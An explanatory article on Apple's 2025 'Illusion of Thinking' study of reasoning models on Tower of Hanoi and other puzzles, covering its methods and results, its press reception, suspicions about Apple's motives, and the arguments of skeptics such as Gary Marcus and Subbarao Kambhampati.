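# Public reception of Apple's 2025 "Illusion of Thinking" study and its claims about machine reasoning

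## What the Apple study tested and what it concluded

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, examines how well AI models solve logic puzzles as the puzzles get larger. It tested "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models solved small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero, which the authors called an accuracy collapse. They interpreted the collapse as a sign of limits in how such models reason. The paper went online in June and set off a public argument about whether AI can reason at all.

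Reasoning models were less than a year old at the time. Some researchers had presented them as a significant step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but the term usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, each often a short word or part of a word, and produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the text so far, including the model's own output, so if the model writes down a wrong puzzle move, it generates the rest of its answer from text that contains the mistake.

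A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, which gives it a place to keep partial results. An ordinary language model can produce a short one if the user asks. A reasoning model (a "large reasoning model", or LRM, in the study) has had extra training to write a long one by default, or to "think out loud", as InfoQ put it in *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models*.

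The training method for one model in the study, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is public knowledge. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the company trained its standard model, DeepSeek-V3, on problems whose answers a program could check. It used reinforcement learning to make outputs that reached a correct answer in the right format more likely. A first version trained only this way produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added example chains of thought and further rounds of training for the full model. The automatic rewards for reasoning depended on the answer, the format and the language but not the individual steps, so a chain of thought could wander or contain errors and still be rewarded.

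Longer chains of reasoning require more computing each time someone uses the model. Letting a model compute for longer to improve its answers is called inference-time scaling. A large part of the Apple researchers' goal was to find out whether it keeps improving answers as problems get harder.

### Why the researchers turned to puzzles

Researchers mostly measure reasoning with mathematics and programming problems, and Shojaee and colleagues began with mathematics. They compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts, giving both the same total number of tokens. Standard models write shorter answers, so they got more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, a widely used problem set. The reasoning models did slightly better on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition,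 and led by a wider margin on the 2025 edition.

The reasoning models' larger advantage on the 2025 competition problems has two possible explanations. Those problems might be harder, so that long chains of thought help more, or the older problems may have leaked into the training data and raised the standard models' scores. Human contestants scored better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones while the models scored worse, which suggests leakage, but the researchers could not determine the cause using published problems. They wanted tasks whose size they could control and whose rules fitted into the prompt, so that a solver needed no outside knowledge. Some of the same team had already questioned models' results on school mathematics in 2024.

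### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack from the first peg to the third, taking one top disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving three disks from the first peg to the third takes seven moves. The large disk cannot move to the third peg until the other two are on the middle peg. Getting them there takes three moves: the small disk goes to the third peg, the medium disk to the middle peg, and the small disk on top of the medium one. The large disk then moves to the third peg. Three more moves place the other two on top of it: the small disk goes to the first peg, the medium disk to the third, and the small disk to the third.

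The same argument works for any number of disks. Before the bottom disk can move, the n − 1 disks above it must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, so five disks take 31 moves, seven take 127, and ten take 1,023.

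Tower of Hanoi has a short solution method. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a paper on a program that searches for other programs, gives it as a procedure of a few lines that calls itself twice. The paper also reports that untrained people find the puzzle hard with more than six disks. The difficulty is unusual because someone who knows the method only has to make a great many moves without losing track.

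Checker Jumping puts n red checkers on the left of a line, n blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. The two colours must change places. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty space or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2n slides. The total, n² + 2n, matches the study's formula, (n + 1)² − 1.

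In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for more. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a two-seat boat can get at most three pairs across, a three-seat boat at most five, and a boat with four or more seats any number.

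In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack. The researchers always started with two stacks in alphabetical order and asked for a single stack that interleaved them. With four blocks, for instance, the stacks A-B and C-D had to become D-B-C-A, reading from the bottom. The solver has to take both stacks apart completely. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which analyzes the same four puzzles, derives a solution length for Blocks World that grows in proportion to the number of blocks, but finds no single formula for the solution length in River Crossing.

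| Puzzle | What n counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^n − 1 (7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 (15 for three, 120 for ten) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | depends on the boat; 11 for three pairs and two seats |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to n |

### How the test worked

The June version and the later peer-reviewed version describe the same basic design. The main experiments compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose these pairs because outsiders could read the reasoning models' chains of thought. For experiments that measured only accuracy, they added OpenAI's o3-mini, at medium and high effort, and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. All the reasoning models dated from January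 and February 2025.

Each model made 25 attempts at every size of every puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The prompt explained the rules, showed a small worked example and asked for the complete list of moves, so a model could not answer with a general rule or a short program.

A simulator then replayed the list, checking each move against the rules and comparing the final position with the goal. A Tower of Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest one, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. On a ten-disk puzzle, a model that made 1,022 correct moves and one illegal move scored the same as a model that made no legal moves.

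This strictness is easy to defend, since a plan with an illegal step does not solve the puzzle. But the headline score does not separate knowing how to solve a puzzle from writing out a very long solution without a mistake. A low score could therefore be a test artefact, a failure caused by how the test was set up or scored rather than by a lack of the ability in question. The researchers also recorded where the first wrong move occurred, and those figures are in some ways more informative than the accuracy curves.

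### What the researchers measured

Both versions of the paper report three regimes. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the long chain of thought helped, and the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models could solve somewhat larger puzzles before this happened.

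On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell sharply at about seven to nine disks. In the June version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, and models still got more than half of their attempts right on puzzles of around a hundred moves. In both versions of the paper, almost none of the solutions Claude tried in its chain of thought were correct with eight or more disks.

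The same Claude model made errors much earlier in River Crossing. According to the June version, it failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, and its answers stayed legal only up to about the fourth move. In ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, its first error often came around move 100. Accuracy fell within each puzzle as the required number of moves rose, but this relation did not hold across puzzles, so the number of moves cannot fully explain the failures.

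"The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that River Crossing with more than two pairs may be rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen it in training. This would be a distribution shift, a difference between the problems a model is given and those it trained on. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. River Crossing also requires the solver to search for a safe sequence, while Tower of Hanoi can be solved by repeating a known pattern. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

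The June version also reported an odd result for Tower of Hanoi alone. Models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with fifteen disks, yet got past move 100 with eight. A solver that followed one fixed procedure should not fail earlier just because the full solution is longer. The authors concluded that the models applied what they had learned inconsistently. However, the researchers ran the models with some randomness, which can be expected to cause occasional early errors.

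The amount of thinking surprised the authors most. As puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the chains began to shorten, even though the models were mostly well below their token limit. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. If inference-time scaling worked without limit, the models should have used at least as much computation on harder puzzles. The token counts cannot show why the models stopped early.

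The researchers then added the full recursive method for Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, in pseudocode, so that a model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected a gain because following a method should take much less computation than finding one. But the method is standard textbook material, and in one annotated example from the study's appendix, a model given two disks recalls both the usual algorithm and the 2^n − 1 formula unprompted. Supplying a method the model already knows would probably not help much. The result is good evidence that the models have trouble carrying out long procedures, but it is not much evidence about whether they can discover one.

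When the researchers read the chains of thought, they found that on easy puzzles a model often reached the right answer early and then kept going, a pattern known as overthinking. In the same two-disk example, the model had the correct three moves almost at once but repeated them at least six times, partly because its reasoning flagged a possible typo in the prompt's description of the goal. On medium puzzles the correct solution tended to appear late, after several wrong ones, and on large puzzles it did not appear.

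### What the authors concluded, and what they conceded

The authors' interpretation goes well beyond their measurements. In the conclusion of the June version, they wrote that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also took the shrinking chains of thought as a sign of a built-in limit to inference-time scaling.

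The researchers hedge with "may be", but "fundamental" is a strong word for what their experiment could establish. They tested a handful of early-2025 models, and their curves show where those models failed. Those results cannot show that later models built on the same approach would face the same barrier. The title also goes further than the evidence, because the accuracy figures cannot distinguish an "illusion" of thinking from thinking that is real but unreliable.

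The June version also has a short section on limitations, where the authors acknowledge that the puzzles "represent a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not reflect real-world problems or those that need a lot of knowledge. They also note that most of their experiments used closed models available only through the companies' online services, which limited how far they could examine the models' internal workings. A simulator can check a puzzle solution move by move, but it may be impossible to check reasoning that precisely in less structured fields. The first limitation is in tension with the paper's conclusion about generalizable reasoning. The authors do not discuss in this section whether the length of the required answers or the all-or-nothing scoring might have caused part of the collapse.

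### Peer review and the revised version

The June version of *The Illusion of Thinking* was a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The paper later passed review at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which accepted it as a poster for its 2025 meeting and published it in the proceedings. In November 2025 the authors posted a revised version, with answers to their critics, on arXiv, the repository that had hosted the preprint.

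The conference text keeps the four puzzles, the 25 attempts, the 64,000-token limit and the three regimes. It adds an appendix that responds to the main criticisms and results for two more models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also mentions a filter that excluded attempts in the wrong format. Some boundaries moved slightly. In the analysis of Claude's chains of thought on Tower of Hanoi, for example, the "simple" puzzles have up to three disks in the June version and up to four in the conference text.

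The wording also changed slightly. The June abstract, which is still on Apple's website, ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". The conference abstract came five months after the public argument about the June wording began. In it, Shojaee and colleagues dropped "crucial" and "true" and wrote of questions about the "nature" of those capabilities. They kept "complete accuracy collapse" and still described the shortening chains of thought as a fundamental limitation.

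## How the press reported the study

Shojaee and colleagues put the paper online on Saturday 7 June 2025, two days before Apple opened WWDC, its annual developer conference. Within days the news had spread from machine learning researchers on X to a national newspaper, science websites and sites that normally cover iPhones. Most reports described the measurements roughly as the paper did, but they often went further in interpreting them. "The Illusion of Thinking" does not claim to prove that AI does not reason, though that is the best-known claim about the study.

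### The first two weeks

One of the first claims to spread was that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". Ruben Hassid, who created a tool that writes LinkedIn posts with a language model, made the claim on X, and VentureBeat later quoted his post as typical of early reactions. An episode of the podcast and video channel AI Explained, *Apple’s ‘AI Can’t Reason’ Claim Seen By 13M+*, discussed what is evidently the same post and put its views at 13.7 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the figure measures the claim's reach rather than how many people opened the paper.

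On Sunday 8 June the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs), published *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, an essay that many news reports quoted. In a passage excerpted on Michael Tsai's blog, Marcus later wrote that well over 150,000 people had read the essay.

The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) appeared on 9 June, with Marcus's phrase "pretty devastating" in the subheading. The article's only other outside expert was Andrew Rogoyski, of the Institute for People-Centred AI at the University of Surrey. He said the industry was "still feeling its way" on AGI, and that the results implied "a potential cul-de-sac in current approaches" because the models handled easier problems but failed on complex ones.

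Rogoyski was right to call the cul-de-sac "potential", because the study tested only one generation of models and so could not show whether later ones would get further. AI Explained gave the example of long multiplication. Models without a calculator fail at it once the numbers are long enough, but OpenAI's o3-mini could handle more digits than the earlier o1-mini. If the point of failure moves with each new model, the failure alone is weak evidence of a dead end. The gains could still run out later, and a single round of tests cannot rule that out.

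The consumer technology press covered the study just as quickly. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) and BGR's *Breakthrough Apple study shows advanced reasoning AI doesn’t actually reason at all* (2025) came out on the Monday. On Tuesday The Guardian's opinion section published a version of Marcus's essay, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, with a subheading describing the tech world as "reeling". The presenter of AI Explained replied that no serious AI researcher would have been surprised. Neither claim was based on a survey. In 9to5Mac's *Apple’s LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models*, Marcus Mendes argued that the reactions were overblown and the findings old, but that it was good for the wider public to hear about them.

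On 11 June Ars Technica published a longer report by Benj Edwards, *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly “reason” through problems*, in which several of the study's critics explained their views. Edwards also compared the study with an earlier test of reasoning models on problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing competition. Most models had scored under 5 percent, and none had produced a perfect proof in nearly 200 attempts. The comparison was useful because writing a proof is a different kind of task from producing a long list of puzzle moves, but the results were soon out of date. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Tsai's blog noted.

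In the second week, the press began covering replies to the study. VentureBeat covered a rebuttal co-written with an AI model. On 15 June the software developer Simon Willison wrote, in a short post about the replies, that the paper "got way more attention than it warranted". Fudzilla published *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) on 16 June. The next day, Tech Brew mentioned "several rebuttals" in the subheading of *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models*.

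### Four claims of increasing strength

Reports on the paper differed widely in their conclusions. The headline of Live Science's *Cutting-edge AI models from OpenAI and DeepSeek undergo 'complete collapse'* stays fairly close to the data. The headline of *Work-shy AI collapses under questioning*, from the telecoms trade site RCR Wireless, ends with the debunking of AGI. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

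| Claim | Example in print | Outlet | The authors' position in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models failed these puzzles past a certain size | "complete collapse" when "problems get too difficult" | Live Science | They measured it |
| Reasoning models have fundamental limits | Researchers "have found 'fundamental limitations'" | The Guardian | They state it in their conclusion |
| Models match patterns and do not reason | "advanced reasoning AI doesn't actually reason at all" | BGR | They hint at it in the title and ask it as a question in the text |
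| The industry's route to AGI is blocked | "Apple debunks AGI myth" | RCR Wireless | They do not make this claim |

Press coverage slightly broadened even the study's weakest claim. The headlines in The Guardian and Live Science refer to "problems" rather than puzzles, and a reader could reasonably take "problems" to include legal research or medical diagnosis. The study's abstract encourages this reading because it mentions a collapse "beyond certain complexities" without adding that complexity here means the number of disks, checkers, blocks or people.

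The second claim came from the paper itself. Shojaee and colleagues wrote, without hedging, that their findings "reveal fundamental limitations in current models". The Guardian quoted them fairly, but in doing so repeated their overstatement. They were more careful about "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", writing that current approaches "may be encountering" them. The Guardian kept that hedge. Ben Lovejoy's 9to5Mac report, *Approaching WWDC, Apple researchers dispute claims that AI is capable of reasoning*, dropped it by joining two passages from the conclusion in reverse order and replacing the hedged half of a sentence with an ellipsis.

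The reports differ from the paper on the third claim. In their introduction, Shojaee and colleagues ask whether the models are capable of generalizable reasoning or rely on "different forms of pattern matching". The paper never settles the question, but MacRumors wrote that the "take-home" of the findings was that the models rely on sophisticated pattern matching instead of genuine reasoning. MobileSyrup's *Apple research suggests AI reasoning models don’t actually reason* cites MacRumors as its source and presents the journalist's summary sentence as "the researchers' findings".

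BGR similarly reported as fact that the models do well on mathematics tests because they saw such tests in training and memorized the steps. "The Illusion of Thinking" suggests test problems leaking into the training data only as a possible explanation for some of the mathematics scores.

Still, Iman Mirzadeh, the study's co-lead author, came close to making the third claim in a private message to Marcus, writing that, judging by the models' chains of thought, "their process is not logical and intelligent". Marcus published the remark, and Edwards repeated it. Journalists therefore had some grounds for thinking the authors believed something stronger than they had written. But the message gives Mirzadeh's opinion of what the chains of thought show, and the study didn't measure whether a process is intelligent. The paper's title also contributed to the stronger reading. John Gruber, a well-known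 Apple commentator, wrote that the paper "shows, or at least strongly suggests" that these models don't reason, and admitted he had only skimmed it.

The paper says little about AGI, mentioning it in passing in the introduction and not at all in the conclusion. Yet VentureBeat reported that, according to the authors, the models' design was not a viable path to AGI, and RCR Wireless declared that Apple had "shown AGI as a pipedream". Drawing these conclusions from the data requires assuming that failure on long puzzles reflects a general inability to reason, that more training or outside tools would not fix it, and that AGI needs the missing ability. The study tested none of these assumptions. Edwards wrote, more defensibly, that the results may suggest long chains of thought are not the path to general intelligence that some had hoped for.

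### What the reports left out or got wrong

"The Illusion of Thinking" acknowledges that its puzzles are a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but only some of the coverage included this caveat. Live Science, Edwards and Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, quoted it, and the Guardian mentioned it in one sentence. MacRumors, BGR, MobileSyrup and RCR Wireless, which made some of the strongest claims, left it out.

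Information Age was also the only one of these outlets to point out that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released somewhat better reasoning models since Apple ran its tests. Several others made the tested models sound newer or more numerous than they were. The Guardian listed OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini Thinking among them, and Live Science named o1, o3 and Gemini. The paper doesn't report puzzle results for any of these. The OpenAI model in the experiments was o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. The mistake probably comes from the paper's first paragraph, which names o1, o3 and Gemini Thinking as examples of reasoning models. A reader of The Guardian would have thought that OpenAI's best model at the time had failed, though Apple had not reported testing it.

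A second error was to confuse the models' effort with their ability. "The Illusion of Thinking" reported that effort, measured in chain-of-thought tokens, rose with puzzle size and then fell. Information Age described this as a rise and fall in reasoning ability, but accuracy did not rise as the puzzles grew. Victor Tangermann's Futurism article, *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper That Pours Cold Water*, mentioned only the decline, but also described it as a decline in ability. Tangermann also blamed "overthinking" for the failures on hard problems, whereas the paper used the word for wasted work on easy ones.

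Tangermann and Live Science both cited evidence that newer reasoning models make up facts more often than older ones. Live Science reported that in OpenAI tests asking for facts about people, o3 gave false information 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1. Those tests measured how well models recall facts, while the Apple puzzles were designed to be solvable without outside facts. Presenting the two results together makes them look like one general decline, which neither study set out to test.

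Few reports discussed how people would do on the same puzzles, and "The Illusion of Thinking" included no human scores. VentureBeat's reporter asked the researchers about human performance on X and by email but had received no reply by publication. Tech Brew also mentioned the lack of human scores. Mendes wrote that the models fail on problems "a patient child can master", and the headline on Marcus's opinion piece made the same comparison. A child can learn the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, but eight disks take 255 moves, and Marcus conceded in the piece that many adults make mistakes at that size.

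The choice of experts also shaped the coverage. Both outside experts in The Guardian thought the results were bad news for the industry, and Lovejoy quoted only Marcus. Edwards added three people who doubted the pessimistic reading: the economist Kevin Bryan, the software engineer Sean Goedecke and Willison. They suggested that the models had stopped early or run out of space for more text. MacDailyNews' *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly think through problems* reprinted only the opening of Edwards's report, which did not include these objections.

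Coverage of the rebuttal had the opposite bias. VentureBeat reported that letting models answer with a short program "eliminated the collapse entirely", but the rebuttal's abstract refers to "preliminary experiments" on Tower of Hanoi. Marcus then reported, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, that the rebuttal had started as a joke and contained mathematical errors.

### Suspicions about Apple's motives

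Apple had no reasoning model on the market, and commentators expected it to announce little about AI at WWDC. Many of them connected this with the paper. BGR pointed to an obvious "grapes are sour" angle, called the timing "questionable" and complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not tell a user what month it was. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Reasoning About the Reasoning of Reasoning Models*, found the paper "fairly convenient for Apple". Bloomberg Opinion's *Apple Greets Developers at WWDC as an AI Spoilsport* acknowledged that the timing "could just be a coincidence". Live Science reported that Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, joked that Apple's new AI strategy was "to prove it doesn't exist". The newsletter Everyday AI asked whether the paper was a "weaponized piece of marketing".

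BGR and Siegler inferred the motive from the paper's release date and Apple's position in the market. Neither cited a document or anyone inside the company. An ordinary academic schedule would also explain the date. The paper's references include a web page accessed on 15 May 2025, the submission deadline for NeurIPS, the conference that later accepted the study. Researchers often post a preprint a few weeks after submitting it. Some of the same team had already published doubts about language models' mathematics the year before. This evidence doesn't rule out that someone at Apple thought about WWDC.

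Even if Apple did want to embarrass its rivals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still have failed at ten-disk Tower of Hanoi under the test's conditions. Siegler recognised this, and said he was not suggesting that the work was illegitimate or even incorrect. A sceptic could repeat the experiment, which is a much better check than guessing at intentions. "The Illusion of Thinking" describes its puzzles and prompts, anyone could pay to use the Claude and OpenAI models, and the DeepSeek models can run on an outsider's own computers.

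A motive could more plausibly affect what a company chooses to study, how its researchers word their conclusions and which results it never releases. Readers can judge the wording for themselves, and "fundamental" is too strong whatever the motive. Nobody outside Apple can know about unreleased results, but the paper does include findings that favour reasoning models, such as their lead on medium-sized puzzles and on recent competition mathematics. The presenter of AI Explained suspected that the authors had dropped mathematics because those results weakened their argument, but they published the results and explained why they found them hard to interpret.

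One of the most popular reader comments under MacRumors' report said that the people who had pretended AI could reason "always had something to sell". That is often true, but their commercial interests, like Apple's market position, are little evidence of whether the models can reason.

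## The case that the study showed AI cannot really reason

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati had doubted machine reasoning before Apple's researchers tested it, for different reasons. Marcus argues that neural networks, the trainable programs behind language models, fail on problems unlike those they were trained on. Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, argues that a chain of thought does not reliably show how a model reached its answer. When the study appeared, the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe posted on X that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd LLM reasoning ability", using Marcus's name as a verb for exposing overhyped AI. Marcus replied that the paper had "Kambhampati'd" the models as well.

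### Marcus's argument

Marcus starts from the claim that neural networks can handle new problems that resemble their training data but tend to fail as problems become less similar to it. He considers this problem, known as distribution shift, the most important weakness of language models.

Marcus then takes the Apple study as evidence that reasoning models still have this weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi less than 80 percent of the time and almost never solved eight disks, although programs that solve the puzzle are widely available online. Putting the method in the prompt did not help. Marcus also worries about the success on small puzzles, because a model that manages four disks can "seduce you into thinking" it has a general solution, and a user cannot know in advance at what size it will fail.

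Finally, Marcus draws a conclusion about AGI. He wrote that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with a computer program in 1957, and that first-semester students still do so. If a billion-dollar system can't, he argued, the chances that such models will reach AGI "seem truly remote". That conclusion depends on how AGI is defined. Marcus wants it to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, so he does not excuse the models because people make mistakes too. Someone who defines AGI by human performance could accept everything he says about the puzzles and still reject his conclusion.

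### The experiments of 1998 and 2001

Marcus traces the first step to his own research in the 1990s. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he asked whether the neural networks then popular in psychology could learn rules that apply to any input, such as "the output is the same as the input". People learn such a rule from a few examples and apply it to new cases.

Marcus described every input as a list of features. An input lies inside the "training space" if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any value never appeared. He argued that the common types of neural network could generalize rules inside this space but not beyond it.

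*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, gives a small example. The training inputs are four-digit binary numbers that all end in 0, such as 1010 and 0100, and the correct output is always a copy of the input. People asked for the output for 1111 say 1111, but the network generally produced 1110.

The cause was back-propagation, the standard training method. It changes a connection only if the input unit it comes from is active, so the connections from the last input unit, which was always 0, never changed. It also adjusts the connections into each output unit according to that unit's own errors, so what the network learned about copying the first three digits did not carry over to the fourth, where the answer had always been 0.

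Marcus found the same failure with words. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", a sentence-predicting network could not complete "a blicket is a". Seven-month-old infants did better on a comparable task. Marcus and his colleagues played them two minutes of syllables in one pattern, such as "ga na ga", and then new syllables in either the same pattern or a different one. The infants looked longer when the pattern changed, which suggests that they had learned the pattern as well as the sounds.

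These results do not transfer directly to language models. They concern small networks in which each word had its own unit, and Marcus wrote that other designs could learn such rules. A modern model splits an unfamiliar word into tokens that appeared in its training data, so "blicket" would fall inside the training space as he defined it in 1998. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi would too, because both the puzzle and its solution use only familiar tokens.

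In 2025, Marcus wrote more loosely about going beyond the training distribution, meaning that a problem is unlike those a model was trained on. That may well be a real weakness, but his evidence for it is now a pattern of failures rather than a mathematical argument. Marcus also grants that networks handle distribution shift somewhat better than they did in 1998.

The looser claim is hard to test because outsiders don't know what the models trained on. In the revised version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that, without this knowledge, they cannot easily say which puzzle is harder for a model. Claude went wrong much sooner in River Crossing than in the more famous Tower of Hanoi, which fits Marcus's account. The collapse between seven and eight disks fits it less well, because the eight-disk puzzle takes about twice as many moves but is hardly less familiar.

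The revised version strengthens one part of the skeptics' case. It reports that supplying a method for Checker Jumping did not help either, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. That method is probably less familiar to the models than the one for the Tower of Hanoi, so seeing it should have helped them more. The researchers call for more work on how well these models manipulate symbols, and cite *The Algebraic Mind*.

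### Kambhampati's argument about chains of thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that models give better answers when they write intermediate steps first, but object to treating those steps as a record of thinking. Training usually rewards only the answer, so nothing forces the steps to reflect how the model reached it. DeepSeek had highlighted an "aha moment" in its model's output, but a model that learned from human writing can produce the word "aha" without having had an insight.

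The group asks whether a model's written steps lead to its answer in a way that a reader could check. It sets aside whether models reason as humans do, which it considers hard to pin down. Establishing that the steps lead to the answer is nearly impossible for a large model, whose chains of thought can ramble for pages, so the group built a small case in which a program could check every step.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a correct path and a log of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found the path. The models learned to write such a log before giving their answer. The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the logs, so that each maze had another maze's log. If the logs help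 by teaching a model to search, shuffling them should ruin its performance.

The model trained on shuffled logs found valid paths more often than the model trained on correct logs. On new mazes of the same type, the shuffled-log model succeeded 83.3 percent of the time and the correct-log model 79.9 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for a model trained without logs. On cave-like mazes, which neither log-trained model had seen in training, the shuffled-log model solved 11.7 percent and the correct-log model solved none. None of the shuffled-log model's correct paths came with a valid log.

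In a smaller experiment, mixing some shuffled logs with correct ones made performance worse than using either kind alone. The group suggests that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the logs, regardless of what the logs mean. Log length was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote an extremely long log for a grid with no walls.

The experiment shows that intermediate text can help a model even if it doesn't mean what it appears to mean. It cannot show that this happens in Claude or DeepSeek-R1, which are far larger and learned from far more varied text, though the group got largely similar results when it further trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model. But training on correct logs also had an effect. On familiar types of maze, 97.7 percent of the valid paths from the model trained on correct logs came with a valid log. In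 a separate test with harder mazes than those in training, the share fell to about half.

Kambhampati's argument also weakens part of the Apple study. If a chain of thought does not record the process behind an answer, its faults are poor evidence about that process. Yet Mirzadeh, in a message to Marcus, judged the models' process by their chains of thought, and the study treats shorter chains as a sign of less effort. Marcus presents his own criticism and Kambhampati's as supporting each other, but anyone persuaded by Kambhampati should give less weight to the study's reading of the chains and more to its accuracy scores, since an illegal move in the final answer is a failure whatever the chain of thought means.

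Kambhampati is also less critical than Marcus of the models' usefulness. In a message Marcus published, Kambhampati wrote that their failure to learn any single algorithm reliably "is not a complete deal killer on their use". He thinks reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer outputs.

His group had reached a similar view of OpenAI's first reasoning models the year before. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that o1 planned much better than ordinary language models but was expensive to run and could not guarantee that its plans were correct. They recommended adding a separate program to check each plan. Marcus favours a related remedy, which is to combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

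### The other tests that skeptics cited

Marcus pointed to other tests with similar results in answer to the objection that four puzzles are too few to support a claim about reasoning in general. One test, by Tal Linzen of New York University, closely resembled Apple's. Models handled small artificial grammars and short strings, but their accuracy dropped quickly as the grammars grew larger and the strings longer. Skeptics also cited tests of mathematical proof and competitive programming.

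In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe the USA Mathematical Olympiad test that Edwards compared with the Apple study. They gave models the six problems of the 2025 contest within hours of their release, before solutions could have entered the training data. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs for each problem out of seven points, for a maximum total of 42.

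In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Ernest Davis and Marcus were troubled less by the first models' low scores than by faulty proofs confidently presented as complete. The problems are hard for professional mathematicians too, but a human contestant usually knows when a proof has failed. Such proofs are perhaps the skeptics' best evidence about reliability, since a user who cannot check a proof has no warning that it is wrong.

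For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from programming contests as the contests took place, to limit leaks into training data. They sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard using ratings based on human results. No model they tested solved any of the hard problems on its first attempt.

The table includes three of the models that Apple tested, followed by two that came out slightly later, in March and April 2025.

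| Model | Olympiad proofs (out of 42) | Programming: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 1.5 | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |

The newer models did much better on the proofs. A May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6, or 30 percent, with full marks on the first problem in all four attempts. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the graders no longer saw fully anonymous solutions. Also, of the models with higher scores, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the others could have trained on them.

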